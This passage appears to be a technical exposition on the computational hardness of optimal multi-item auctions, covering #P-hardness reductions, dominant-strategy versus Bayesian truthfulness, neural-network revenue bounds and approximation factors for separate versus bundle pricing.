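The corresponding prior has one item for each integer and one extra item. Every item's value is high with the same probability h, and the ratio of high to low value is the same for all items, so they differ only in scale. The $\Delta_j$ encode the integers and include a large common term that puts types with more high values earlier in the order. The extra item has $\Delta_j=1$.

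In a small example, items 1 and 2 have gaps $\Delta_1=5$ and $\Delta_2=7$ between their high and low values, and item 3, the extra item, has $\Delta_3=1$. Each low value is 1.75 times its gap, and each item has its high value with probability 0.7. Item 1 is then worth 8.75 or 13.75, item 2 is worth 12.25 or 19.25, and item 3 is worth 1.75 or 2.75.

| High items | Cost | Capacity | Flow absorbed | Utility |
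|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | supplies 0.429 | – | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.236 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 7 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.236 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.236 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 13 | 0.169 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer with a high value only for item 2 always gets item 3, because her utility would be 1 higher if her value for item 3 were also high. A buyer with a high value only for item 1 never gets item 3. Running the auction once for either type is therefore enough to determine that 5 comes before 7.

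With 100 integers, there are about $10^{29}$ sets of 50. The capacities depend only on how many items are high, so it's easy to compute how many types of a given size the flow will fill, but hard to tell which ones. Daskalakis and colleagues can therefore choose h so that the supply runs out exactly at the k-th set. To test whether a set of integers ranks among the first k, they run the auction for the type whose low items are the extra item and those in the set. A buyer of this type gets the extra item for certain if the set is among the first k, and never gets it otherwise.

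The answer doesn't depend on the auction's format. There is only one optimal direct mechanism here, so by the revelation principle, every optimal auction gives each type the same outcome as that mechanism.

### Simple deterministic menus are also hard

The optimal menus in this proof contain many lotteries, so the proof doesn't show that finding the best deterministic auction is hard. Requiring the auction to be deterministic can even make the problem easier. Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms for an Additive Buyer* that for a unit-demand buyer with independent values, the randomized problem is #P-hard while the deterministic one is in NP.

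For an additive buyer, the deterministic problem is also #P-hard, even when each item has only two possible values. It remains hard even if the seller knows that the best deterministic menu is unique and consists only of a price for each item and a discounted price for the grand bundle. With m items, such a menu needs only m + 1 numbers, so the hardness does not come from the menu's length.

Their prior has an even number of ordinary items and one special item. Each ordinary item is usually worth 1 but occasionally worth about H, a very large number. The special item is worth σ or σ + α, where σ is far larger still and α is about H times half the number of ordinary items. One of two menus is always the best deterministic one:

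- the grand bundle at the sum of all the low values, which every type buys;
- each item at its high value, and the grand bundle at α more than the sum of the low values.

Under the second menu, a buyer who values the special item at σ buys the bundle only if her high ordinary items make up for α. She always buys it if more than half of the ordinary items are high, and never if fewer than half are. If exactly half are high, her choice depends on small differences between the high values, which encode the integers of a counting problem. The revenue from the second menu therefore depends on how many half-size sets of these integers reach a given sum. Chen and colleagues set the probability of the special item's high value so that the second menu is better exactly when this number is at least t.

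They still have to rule out every other deterministic menu. Because this is an integer program, they can't use linear programming duality. Instead, they remove many of its constraints and show that any solution of the relaxed program other than these two can be changed to earn more.

It follows that deciding whether separate item prices are the best deterministic menu is #P-hard, and so is deciding whether a single bundle price is the best such menu. Neither question has an efficient general test unless #P problems can be solved efficiently.

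Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of items. Each of the $2^m$ bundles has a price, and comparisons between bundles divide the space of possible price lists into regions where every type's choice stays the same. Revenue is linear within each region, so the algorithm only needs to check the regions' corners, of which there are polynomially many.

### Items with the same prior

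Both proofs use items with different priors. Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem B that computing the optimal revenue exactly and constructing an optimal mechanism are both #P-hard even when all items have the same prior. The prior in their proof has 2m + 2 possible values.

They start from a prior under which two bundle prices tie. Let each item be worth a with probability p and a + 1 otherwise. A bundle price of ma always sells, while a price of ma + 1 loses only the lowest type, whose probability is $p^m$. The two prices earn the same if

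$$ma=p^{-m}-1.$$

For two items and p = 1/2, this gives values of 1.5 and 2.5. A price of 3 for the pair always sells and earns 3. A price of 4 sells with probability 3/4, so it also earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average. For ten items, the same calculation gives a = 102.3, which is where the best bundle price changed in the earlier ten-item example.

If the seller tosses a coin to choose between the prices 3 and 4, she still earns 3. The flow with weights 1/8 and 3/8 proves that no auction earns more. The virtual values are 0 for both items at (1.5, 1.5), 1 for the low item of a middle type and 2.5 for every high item, so the bound is (0 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 5)/4 = 3. Because the lowest type's virtual values are zero, selling the pair to that type doesn't change the revenue. A small change in the prior can therefore decide which price is better.

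### Rare values that break the tie

Suppose we want to count the subsets of {2, 3} that sum to 3. Because the items have the same prior, any value can occur for either item or both. Liu and colleagues use a digit encoding to make pairs of values correspond to subsets. Here, it gives 11 for leaving out 2, 13 for taking 2, 33 for leaving out 3, and 36 for taking 3. Even if numbers can repeat, the only pairs that sum to 47 are 11 + 36 and 36 + 11, which both represent the subset {3}.

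Of the 16 ordered pairs, 8 have a sum of at least 47 and 6 have a sum of at least 48. The difference is 2, so there is one solution, counted in both orders. In general, the difference is m! times the number of solutions, so we can find the number of solutions by counting how many combinations reach a given threshold.

To put this count into the prior, we add four rare values near 2:

| Encoded number | Value of an item |
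|---|---|
| 11 | 1.98775 |
| 13 | 1.98975 |
| 33 | 2.00975 |
| 36 | 2.01275 |

Two of these values add up to at least 4 exactly when their encoded numbers add up to at least 47. For example, the values for 11 and 36 add up to 4.0005, while those for 13 and 33 add up to 3.9995.

Let each rare value have probability η/4, taken from the probability of the value 1.5. A price of 3 still always sells. A price of 4 now also sells for 8 of the 16 combinations of rare values. Each of these combinations has probability (η/4)², so a price of 4 earns 3 + 4 × 8 × (η/4)² = 3 + 2η².

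To compare the count with any whole number c, Liu and colleagues raise all the values and both prices slightly. This favors the lower price, since every type pays it. They choose the increase so that the two prices would earn the same revenue at a count of c + 1/2. The lower price then earns more if the count is at most c, and the higher price earns more otherwise.

Knowing the exact optimal revenue for a single prior with c = 0 is enough to find the count. A procedure that runs an optimal auction shows only whether the lowest type gets an item, and therefore whether the count is at most c. Binary search over c then finds the count. With ten items, there are $20^{10}$ combinations, so 44 such tests are enough for each threshold.

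### Why no other auction does better

This works only if no other auction earns more than the better of the two prices. The rare values create new types, and a complicated menu might exploit them.

Liu and colleagues rule this out with a stability argument. They first measure how far an auction's revenue under the original prior falls below the optimum of 3. This loss is the virtual surplus the auction gives up, plus the weighted sum of the slacks in the constraints with positive weight. Every type except the lowest has probability 1/4 and virtual values of at least 1, so an auction that loses only 0.001 withholds an item from any of these types with probability at most 0.004. Those weights are at least 1/8, so each of these constraints has a slack of at most 0.008. An auction with a small loss must therefore treat the original types almost exactly as a coin toss between the two prices would.

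The new types limit what such an auction can gain, because each can report one of the original types instead. Those who value the pair at just under 4 cause the most trouble. If the seller lowers the price from 4 to 3.9995, she loses 0.0005 from each of about three quarters of buyers but also sells to the types who value the pair at 3.9995. The lower price raises revenue if those types have a total probability of more than about 0.01 percent.

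The construction therefore keeps every type below the threshold a known distance from it and makes the probability of the rare values very small compared with that distance. Liu and colleagues show that an auction's extra gain is then at most a quarter of its loss under the original prior, so any auction with a positive loss earns less than the corresponding coin toss between the two prices. The coin toss earns the most when it always selects the better price.

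Every optimal auction must treat the lowest type exactly as the better price does, so the reduction works with any optimal auction. Posting the better price is a deterministic auction, so the result also holds when lotteries are not allowed.

| Result | Values per item | Items | Optimal menu in the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | 2 | different scales | many lotteries |
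| Chen and colleagues | 2 | different priors | item prices and a discounted bundle (best without lotteries) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2m + 2 | same prior | one bundle price |

The problem can therefore be hard even with simple menus or identical items. In the last case, the seller knows that one of two bundle prices is optimal, but deciding which is hard. For identical items, though, the problem takes polynomial time if either the number of items or the number of values is fixed.

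### Is exact optimality too much to ask?

A seller may not care which of two nearly equal prices is better. In Liu and colleagues' construction with ten items, the two prices earn about 1,023 each, and their revenues differ by less than $10^{-280}$.

The theorem does rule out some approximations. The number of digits needed to tell the two revenues apart is polynomial in the length of the input, so it's also #P-hard to compute the optimal revenue to a requested number of digits. But the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Such an algorithm might need at least $10^{280}$ steps for an error of $10^{-280}$. Daskalakis and colleagues say that their theorem also leaves open whether an algorithm can earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the input.

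Exact optimality is still a reasonable standard to test, because Myerson's method achieves it for one item and the linear program achieves it whenever the list of types is short. The hardness results show that no efficient method can achieve it for every prior with many items. Daskalakis and colleagues see this as a justification for approximation, which researchers had already used widely without proof that it was necessary. For one additive buyer with independent items, *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) proves that the better of separate prices and a single bundle price earns at least a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

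## Why many buyers make dominant-strategy auctions hard

The hard problems so far had one buyer and many items. With only two items, a buyer has just K² types, so any hardness must come from the number of buyers. An algorithm can find the best BIC auction for two items in polynomial time by working with the average winning probabilities that Cai and colleagues use. But in October 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that computing the optimal revenue and constructing an optimal auction for two items are both #P-hard under DSIC, even when all values are independent draws from one prior (Theorem C). BIC and DSIC therefore differ in complexity as well as in revenue, unless polynomial-time algorithms exist for every problem in #P.

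The proof that the optimal revenue is hard to compute turns a subset-sum problem with r integers into an auction with 2r + 2 buyers and 8r + 6 possible values. Ten integers give 22 buyers with 7,396 types each. The compact BIC program then has about 488,000 variables, while the DSIC program has to cover about $10^{85}$ type profiles. Merging profiles that differ only by swapping interchangeable buyers still leaves about $10^{64}$ classes of profiles. Both the number of buyers and the number of values have to grow with r, because fixing either one makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

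### Menus and their capacities

In a DSIC auction, each buyer in effect chooses from a menu that depends only on the other buyers' reports. The limited supply of each item is the only constraint that links different buyers' menus.

Liu and colleagues describe a menu by its capacities $y_1$ and $y_2$, the highest probabilities with which it gives the buyer item 1 and item 2. For the priors in their proof, a flow shows that a menu's expected revenue is at most $\gamma(y_1+y_2)$, where γ is a constant slightly below 1. The menus that reach this bound, which they call canonical, treat three groups of types differently:

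- Buyers who value both items below 1 get nothing.
- Single-item buyers value one item at 1 or slightly more and the other far enough below 1. They get only a chance of the item they value more.
- Bundle buyers, who make up the rest, get item 1 with probability $y_1$ and item 2 with probability $y_2$, and pay $y_1+y_2$.

A single-item buyer who wants item 1 gets it with probability $y_1-\beta y_2$, where β is slightly below 1 and depends on her value for the item. Giving her more would tempt bundle buyers with higher values for item 1 to imitate her. The capacities $y_1$ and $y_2$ of a canonical menu must be almost equal. In the limiting case where both equal y, she gets the item with probability (1 − β)y. Liu and colleagues call 1 − β her coefficient, and they choose the prior's possible values so that these coefficients encode the subset-sum problem.

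If every menu is canonical, expected revenue is γ times the total expected capacity, so the seller's problem is to make this total as large as supply allows.

### How the scarcer item switches

Consider four buyers, each a bundle buyer or a single-item buyer, in the limiting case of equal capacities. If a buyer who faces three bundle buyers is also a bundle buyer, the four share each item equally, so her capacity is 1/4. If she is instead a single-item buyer with coefficient a, she still chooses from the same menu and takes a/4 of her item, which leaves 1 − a/4 for the three bundle buyers. Each of them therefore has a capacity of (1 − a/4)/3.

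The calculation continues this way, adding one single-item buyer at a time. Liu and colleagues prove that this greedy method gives the largest total capacity for their priors, where single-item buyers are rare. A bundle buyer gets both items with the same probability, so the scarcer item limits her chance of getting both.

To see how this can solve a counting problem, take the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5. Let the ordinary single-item buyers have coefficients 0.021, 0.022, 0.023 and 0.024, one for each number in the list. A special single-item buyer has coefficient 0.040 + R/1000, where R is a number we can vary. At one profile, the special buyer wants item 1, the ordinary buyers for the numbers 1 and 4 want item 2, and the fourth buyer wants the bundle. The greedy method gives these probabilities:

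| R | Item 1 taken by the special buyer | Item 2 taken by the two ordinary buyers | Bundle buyer's chance of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0216718 | 0.0221718 | 0.9778282 |
| 5 | 0.0221644 | 0.0221644 | 0.9778356 |
| 6 | 0.0226569 | 0.0221569 | 0.9773431 |

The gap between the amounts taken is half the gap between the special buyer's coefficient and the sum of the other two. Item 2 is therefore scarcer when R is below 5, and item 1 when R is above 5. As R rises, the bundle buyer's chance increases very slightly until R reaches 5, then falls much faster.

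### Counting the switches

The optimal revenue is an average over all profiles, so we can't tell from it what happens at this one. But the graph of total capacity against R has a kink at 5, and every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 contributes to it. Under the prior, each number in the list is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, so the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are equally likely and change the slope by the same amount. We can then tell from the size of the kink that there are two pairs.

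Pairs with other sums cause kinks at other whole numbers. The ordinary coefficients share a 0.020 term, which is doubled for the special buyer. This ensures that no other comparison between the two sides changes its outcome as R varies near 5. At all other profiles, the capacities are polynomials in R of degree at most 3, or at most n − 1 with n buyers.

Finite differences remove these polynomials. If we compute a quantity at equally spaced values of R, taking the differences between neighboring values removes any constant. Taking differences again removes any straight line, and each further round removes polynomials of the next degree. In the table, the bundle buyer's chance rises by 0.0000074 and then falls by 0.0004925, so the second difference is about −0.0005. If the ordinary buyers had the numbers 1 and 3, the second difference would be zero at the same values of R.

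With four buyers, the fourth difference of the total capacity is a known constant times the number of pairs. Computing it requires the total capacity at five values of R: one just below 5, 5 itself, and three just above. In general, the reduction needs the optimal revenues for n + 1 priors, one for each value of R. These revenues determine the total capacities up to a small error, and rounding gives the exact count.

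A subset-sum problem also allows subsets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues handle this by replacing each of the r integers with four encoded numbers, so that every solution corresponds to one choice of exactly 2r of them. They also make all these choices equally likely.

### Why the proof needs a rare, very high value

The argument so far assumes canonical menus, but an optimal auction might use others. The seller could give single-item buyers less than a canonical menu does and use the saved supply to raise capacities elsewhere. Some menus would then earn less than γ per unit of capacity, but the extra capacity might make up for this loss. If it did, we could no longer recover the count from the optimal revenue.

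To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a very high value H to the prior with small probability π. A buyer who values item 1 at H can imitate the ordinary type that gets item 1 with probability $y_1$, so the seller can collect only about $H(1-y_1)$ from her. Each extra unit of capacity therefore costs about πH in expected revenue. For example, if γ = 0.99, H = 980 and π = 0.001, an extra unit of capacity earns 0.99 from ordinary types but costs 0.98, for a net gain of only about 0.01.

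The proof then shows that the seller can replace any menu with a canonical one without raising any winning probability. This lowers the capacities by at most a constant times the amount by which the original menu's revenue fell short of its bound. The seller can replace all menus at once without exceeding supply, because no buyer gets more than before. If the net value of capacity is small enough, the replacement raises revenue whenever any original menu fell short of its bound. In every optimal auction, all menus are therefore canonical at profiles where nobody reports H.

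### Constructing the auction

This proof computes the count from optimal revenues. It doesn't show that an optimal auction is hard to run, because revenue is an average over exponentially many profiles and can be hard to compute even when the auction is easy to run. Liu and colleagues therefore construct a second set of priors, for which the outcome at a single profile gives the answer to a hard question.

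The profile has 4r + 4 buyers: two bundle buyers, two single-item buyers who want item 1, and 4r who want item 2. In the limiting case, the coefficients on the two sides have the same sum, so the remaining supplies of the two items are equal. A small change in one coefficient breaks the tie, leaving more of item 1 than of item 2 if a chosen threshold is above a quantity J, and less if it is below. J comes from the same greedy calculation and has kinks at subset sums. Binary search over the threshold finds J, and a second difference of three values of J gives the number of solutions.

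The value H also ensures that, in an optimal auction, all menus relevant to this comparison have the larger capacity for the same item. Otherwise, because only the average capacities are fixed, some menus could have a larger capacity for item 1 and others for item 2, which would obscure the comparison. A buyer who values item 1 at H gets it for certain, so the seller can still earn extra revenue from her by selling the unused capacity for item 2. Liu and colleagues choose the prior so that mixing menus with opposite imbalances would reduce this extra revenue.

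The two bundle buyers can't both get the same item with probability close to 1, so the imbalance between their chances of the two items has a known minimum size. Their four winning probabilities therefore determine the result of the comparison, whichever optimal auction the algorithm uses.

Liu and colleagues say in a note on AI methodology that they conceived the two-value auction and the single-buyer hardness result themselves. They say that Theorem C came out of intensive discussion with the language model GPT-6 Pro, which did much of the technical work, and that they verified all the proofs.

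### Approximate revenue

Theorem C also applies to approximations when the allowed error e is part of the input. No polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal DSIC revenue to however many digits are requested unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

The reduction in the proof requires computing the revenue extremely precisely. With ten integers, the error must be below $10^{-200}$, even though all values are at most 1. So, as in the single-buyer case, the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/e, or a fast algorithm for a fixed error such as 0.01.

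For values between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of items, Daskalakis and Weinberg compute an auction whose revenue is within any fixed ε of optimal, in time polynomial in the number of buyers. Their BIC auction is exactly truthful, but their dominant-strategy version is only approximately truthful.

### Which cases are hard

The table lists what is known about exact optimization under DSIC when all nm values are independent draws from one prior. Each entry applies both to computing the optimal revenue and to constructing an optimal auction.

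| Buyers n | Items m | Values K | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | any | polynomial | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| fixed | any | fixed | polynomial | Daskalakis and Weinberg |
| any | fixed | fixed | polynomial | Daskalakis and Weinberg |
| any | 1 | any | polynomial | Myerson |
| any | any | 2 | explicit auction, polynomial | Liu and colleagues, Theorem A |
| any | any | fixed, 3 or more | no result listed | Liu and colleagues |
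| 1 | any | any | #P-hard | Liu and colleagues, Theorem B |
| any | 2 | any | #P-hard | Liu and colleagues, Theorem C |
| any | any | any | #P-hard | Liu and colleagues |

Liu and colleagues give neither an algorithm nor a hardness proof for three or more fixed values when both n and m can grow. Symmetry doesn't shrink the linear program enough to settle this case. Ten buyers, ten items and three values give $3^{100}$ profiles, and at least $3.9\times10^{34}$ classes remain after merging profiles that differ only in the order of buyers or items. For interchangeable items under BIC, *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* reports an approximation algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the numbers of buyers and items alone.

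The two-item case becomes solvable in polynomial time under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), but the single-buyer case stays #P-hard because BIC and dominant-strategy truthfulness are equivalent when there is only one buyer. The two-value case relies on the items having the same prior, as the hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues shows.

### Correlated buyers and a listed joint prior

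Hardness also depends on how the input describes the prior. If buyers' values are correlated, the input may list every value profile that can occur, with its probability. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) shows that for a single item, a linear program of size polynomial in this list finds the best randomized DSIC auction. Correlation affects only the objective, because the DSIC constraints don't involve probabilities.

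The auction must also be truthful at profiles that aren't on the list, since a buyer might report a value that never occurs together with the others' values. The program therefore combines each of a buyer's possible values with each set of the others' reports that appears in a listed profile. For n buyers and N listed profiles, there are at most nN² combinations, so three buyers and 100 listed profiles give at most 30,000. If the others' reports don't appear together in any listed profile, the buyer gets nothing.

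Dobzinski and colleagues extend the program to additive buyers and several items. This doesn't contradict Theorem C, because the input there gives only the prior for a single value. Listing the joint prior for 22 buyers with 7,396 types each would take about $10^{85}$ entries.

Finding the best deterministic auction from such a list is harder, even for one item. For two buyers, *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* treats each possible sale as a node in a graph, weighted by the revenue it adds, and connects sales that can't both be part of a truthful auction. Suppose buyer 1 wins when the values are (1,2). Then buyer 1 must also win at (2,2), where her value is higher. Similarly, if buyer 2 wins at (2,1), buyer 2 must win at (2,2). Only one of them can get the item at (2,2), so the sales at (1,2) and (2,1) conflict. The best auction is the conflict-free set of sales with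 the largest total weight.

With two buyers, every conflict is between a sale to buyer 1 and a sale to buyer 2, so an algorithm can find the best set in time proportional to the cube of the list's length. With three buyers, finding that set is NP-hard, and so is approximating the optimal revenue beyond a certain accuracy.

For two buyers, lotteries don't raise revenue, because the seller can implement any randomized truthful auction by choosing at random among deterministic ones. Suppose the two buyers win with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$. The seller draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Buyer 1 wins if it is at most $x_1$, and buyer 2 wins if it is above $1-x_2$. They never both win, because $x_1+x_2\le1$. The winner pays a price that depends only on the draw and the other buyer's report. If the randomized auction is optimal, the deterministic auctions in the mixture must be optimal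 too.

Dobzinski and colleagues give a prior for three buyers under which the best randomized auction earns at least 0.1 percent more than any deterministic one. They also prove that, for any number of buyers, some deterministic auction earns at least three fifths as much as the best randomized auction.

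## Near-optimal revenue when the exact program is too large

A seller who can't compute the optimal auction may be content with one that earns almost as much, but she needs proof of how close it comes. For a particular prior, a flow in the dual program can provide that proof. Some simple auctions also come with a guarantee for every prior in a large class.

### Rounding continuous values to a grid

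In many standard examples, values are continuous, such as uniform between 0 and 1, so the program has infinitely many types. With a finite prior and one buyer, the optimal menu needs at most one entry per type. But Huang (2026) points out in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* that the optimal menu for a continuous prior can require a continuum of lotteries, even if the items' values are independent. In such cases, no finite table describes the optimum exactly.

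The usual remedy is to round each value to a multiple of 1/K. For one buyer with values between 0 and 1, Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, show that rounding down changes the optimal revenue by at most

$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt K}-\frac mK,$$

even if the values are correlated. The revenue from the best bundle price, or from the best separate prices, changes by at most m/K.

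The bound for the bundle holds because rounding lowers the buyer's total value by at most m/K, so a seller who lowers the price by m/K keeps every sale. A longer menu can lose more revenue, because a buyer who is almost indifferent between two entries may switch to a much cheaper one after a tiny change in her values.

The seller can limit this loss by discounting every price by a fraction ε, which favors the expensive entries. Suppose type t chose allocation x and payment p from the original menu, and a nearby type t′ chooses x′ from the discounted menu, at an original price of p′. Each prefers her own choice, and adding the two inequalities gives

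$$\varepsilon\,(p-p')\le (t'-t)\cdot(x'-x)\le \frac mK .$$

The original price of her choice therefore falls by at most m/(εK), and the discount reduces revenue by at most another εm. With ε = 1/√K, the total loss is at most 2m/√K, which is within the bound above.

For two items, this guarantees an error below 0.01 only with about 160,000 grid steps, while 200 steps are enough for the best bundle price. The error is often much smaller in practice, but the seller can't rely on that without further proof.

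### Values between the grid points

An auction computed on a grid satisfies the incentive constraints only for grid types. With one buyer, the seller can easily fix this by offering the menu, along with the option to buy nothing, and letting the buyer choose her favorite entry, whatever her type. But with several buyers, each buyer's menu depends on her rivals' reports, which may also lie between grid points.

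Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, prove that a DSIC auction on a finite set of types always extends to all weighted averages of those types, preserving IR and every outcome on the original set. Their theorem requires that taking items away from buyers always leaves a feasible allocation, which is true here because the seller may keep items. This condition fails in problems such as scheduling, where every job must go to somebody, and they construct a two-person example without it in which no extension exists.

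The theorem gives no guarantee about the extended auction's revenue. In one extension, if exactly one report is off the grid, that buyer takes her favorite entry from her menu, or nothing, and the others get nothing. If two or more reports are off the grid, nobody gets anything. No buyer can gain by lying, because her report never affects the options open to her. But if several buyers have continuous values, their reports are practically never on the grid, so this auction earns nothing.

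A more profitable approach is to round the rivals' reports and let each buyer choose from the corresponding menu. This is also truthful, but two buyers might choose the same item. GemNet, a neural network that Wang, Jiang and Parkes introduced in 2024, computes such menus for several buyers. A mixed integer program then adjusts the prices so that the buyers' choices never exceed supply. The resulting auction is exactly DSIC, so its revenue is a lower bound on the optimum.

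### Flows from a neural network

Measuring how much revenue GemNet misses requires an upper bound on the optimal revenue. Any flow gives one, but under DSIC there is a separate flow for each buyer and each list of rivals' reports. With two buyers, two items and 50 values per item, each buyer has 2,500 types, so a table of the weights between every pair of types, for every report the rival could make, would have about 15.6 billion entries per buyer.

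Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to compute the flows instead. The network takes the rivals' reports as input. For each type u of the buyer, it gives the fraction Π(u,w) of the flow leaving u that goes to each type w, and the fraction that goes to the sink. These fractions add up to 1. If f(u) is the flow entering u from the source, the total flow μ(u) through u satisfies

$$\mu(u)=f(u)+\sum_w \mu(w)\,\Pi(w,u).$$

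This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per type. It has exactly one solution if every type sends at least a small fraction ε to the sink. Multiplying μ(u) by the fractions Π(u,w) gives the weights, which balance at every type for any fractions the network outputs.

In the certificate for 9/4, for example, type (2,2) sends half of its flow to each middle type, the middle types send all of theirs to (1,1), and (1,1) sends all of its flow to the sink. The equations then give flows of 1/4 through (2,2), 3/8 through each middle type and 1 through (1,1), as before. The network can't reproduce these splits exactly, because every type must send some flow to the sink, but ε falls from 0.01 to 0.000005 during training.

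Training draws random profiles, computes the average of the highest positive virtual values, and adjusts the network to lower this average. Because the flow balances by construction, even a badly trained network gives a valid bound, up to rounding error. The final bound is computed over the whole grid rather than a sample, so the method still has to go through every profile once, which limits it to small numbers of buyers and items.

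For priors with a known optimum, the bounds are tight. For example, when two buyers value each of two items at 3 or 4, the network finds the optimal DSIC revenue of 7.4774 to four decimal places.

### From the grid to continuous values

Jiang and colleagues round values up, so with two grid values, a value between 0 and 1 becomes 1/2 or 1, each with probability 1/2. For two buyers and two items, the optimal revenue on this grid is 1.5625, half the 3.125 found earlier for values of 1 and 2. The seller can earn much less than this from the original values, which are lower.

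For uniform priors, a procedure called lifting removes much of the excess. Each grid type w stands for a cell of continuous types just below it. If the grid flow goes from one type to another, lifting spreads it over the two cells, so that each point sends flow to the point in the same position in the other cell. The difference in value between sender and receiver doesn't change, and neither does the correction in the virtual value. A type v in the cell of w therefore has the virtual value

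$$\Phi_j(v)=\Phi_j(w)-(w_j-v_j).$$

The lifted flow still balances because all cells have the same probability. It is feasible for the continuous dual, and the average of its highest positive virtual values is an upper bound on the revenue of every DSIC auction for the continuous prior.

For one buyer and one item with grid values 1/2 and 1, the flow from 1 to 1/2 is 1/2, the virtual values are 0 and 1, and the bound on the grid is 1/2. After lifting, a value v above 1/2 has virtual value v, while a value below 1/2 has virtual value v − 1/2, which is negative. The bound falls to 3/8. With four grid values it falls to 5/16, and the true optimum is 1/4.

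The table gives the results for two buyers and two items with uniform values between 0 and 1.

| Values per item | Exact program on the grid | Network's bound on the grid | Lifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 8 | 1.0574 | 1.0582 | 0.9597 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 12 | not solved | 1.0000 | 0.9342 |
| 25 | not solved | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
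| 50 | not solved | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

With up to ten values per item, the network's bound is at most 0.21 percent above the exact optimum. Lifting has a larger effect than this error. Even with ten values, the exact optimum on the grid is 1.0212, while the lifted bound from a slightly imperfect flow is 0.9437.

### How close the best known auctions come

The lifted bounds can be used to judge auctions found by other neural networks. One such network is RegretNet, which the report of the 69-hour linear program used for comparison. Its auctions are only approximately truthful, so their revenue could be above or below the optimum.

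| Buyers (two uniform items) | GemNet, truthful | RegretNet, approximately truthful | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 |

GemNet earns at least 98.2 percent of the optimal revenue with two buyers and at least 96.3 percent with three. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the lifted bound being higher than the optimal revenue. With one buyer, the optimum is 0.549, while the lifted bound is 0.558 for 50 values per item and 0.552 for 200.

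RegretNet's revenue for two buyers exceeds the upper bound, so no truthful auction can earn that much, even though the measured violation of truthfulness is only 0.001. For three buyers, its revenue is below the bound, so a truthful auction may or may not be able to earn as much.

Lifting in this form requires a uniform prior. For other continuous priors, Jiang and colleagues prove a bound with an added correction, which is the grid spacing times the number of items times the average of the largest inflow-to-probability ratio among the buyers at each profile. For one buyer and one item with K equally likely grid values, the usual chain from each value to the next gives a correction of (K − 1)/(2K), which approaches 1/2 as the grid becomes finer. The correction is certain to vanish only if the smallest fraction sent to the sink stays fixed as the grid becomes finer.

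The bound reported for tests with a Beta(1,2) prior, where low values are more likely than high ones, is for the rounded prior and omits the correction. For two buyers and two items, it is 0.588, compared with GemNet's revenue of 0.558. The 5 percent gap suggests that GemNet does well, but doesn't prove this for the continuous prior.

### Separate prices or one bundle

A seller with many items can't use even a coarse grid, because each buyer has too many types. With one buyer and independent items, she can instead choose between two simple auctions, pricing each item separately or setting a single price for the grand bundle. An auction has an approximation factor of c if the optimal revenue is never more than c times the auction's revenue.

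Selling only the bundle can earn much less than selling the items separately when their values differ greatly. In an example by Hart and Nisan, item i is worth $M^i$ with probability $M^{-i}$ and otherwise nothing. With M = 100 and three items, selling each item separately at its high value earns 1 per item, for a total of 3. The best bundle price earns only about 1.01, because a price low enough for a buyer who values only the first item is far below what the other two are worth when they have value. With m items, the bundle can earn as little as about 1/m of the revenue from separate sales.

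Separate prices do badly when many similar items have widely varying values. Suppose each item is worth at least k with probability 1/k, for k = 1, …, 10. Every price from 1 to 10 then earns 1 per item, but an item is worth 2.93 on average. With thousands of such items, the buyer's total value is almost always close to its average, so the bundle earns nearly 2.93 per item.

These weaknesses don't occur together, and the better of the two auctions always earns a constant fraction of the optimum. The table gives the best factors that Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove, where $H_m=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$.

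| Auction | Independent items | Independent items with the same prior |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $H_m$ | $H_m$ |
| Grand bundle | less than m + 1 | 2.5 |
| Better of the two | 2.5 | 2.15 |

For two items with the same prior, they also find the exact factor for separate prices, about 1.2785. Kupfer (2016), in *A Note on the Ratio of Revenues Between Selling in a Bundle and Separately*, proves that when the items have the same prior, the bundle earns at least 55.9 percent as much as separate prices, and that this percentage can't be improved.

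*A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) proved that when item values are independent, the better of selling the items separately and selling them all as one bundle earns at least 1/6 of the optimal revenue. Ma and Simchi-Levi lowered this factor from 6 to 5.2 in *Reaping the Benefits of Bundling under High Production Costs* (2015). The factor stayed at 5.2 until the fall of 2026, when three groups improved it within weeks of one another. Cai, Gupta and colleagues at Google reached 3.52 with Cogentic, a system of AI agents that found the proof autonomously. Huang proved a factor of 2.645, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved 2.5.

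### How a flow gives the factor 2.5

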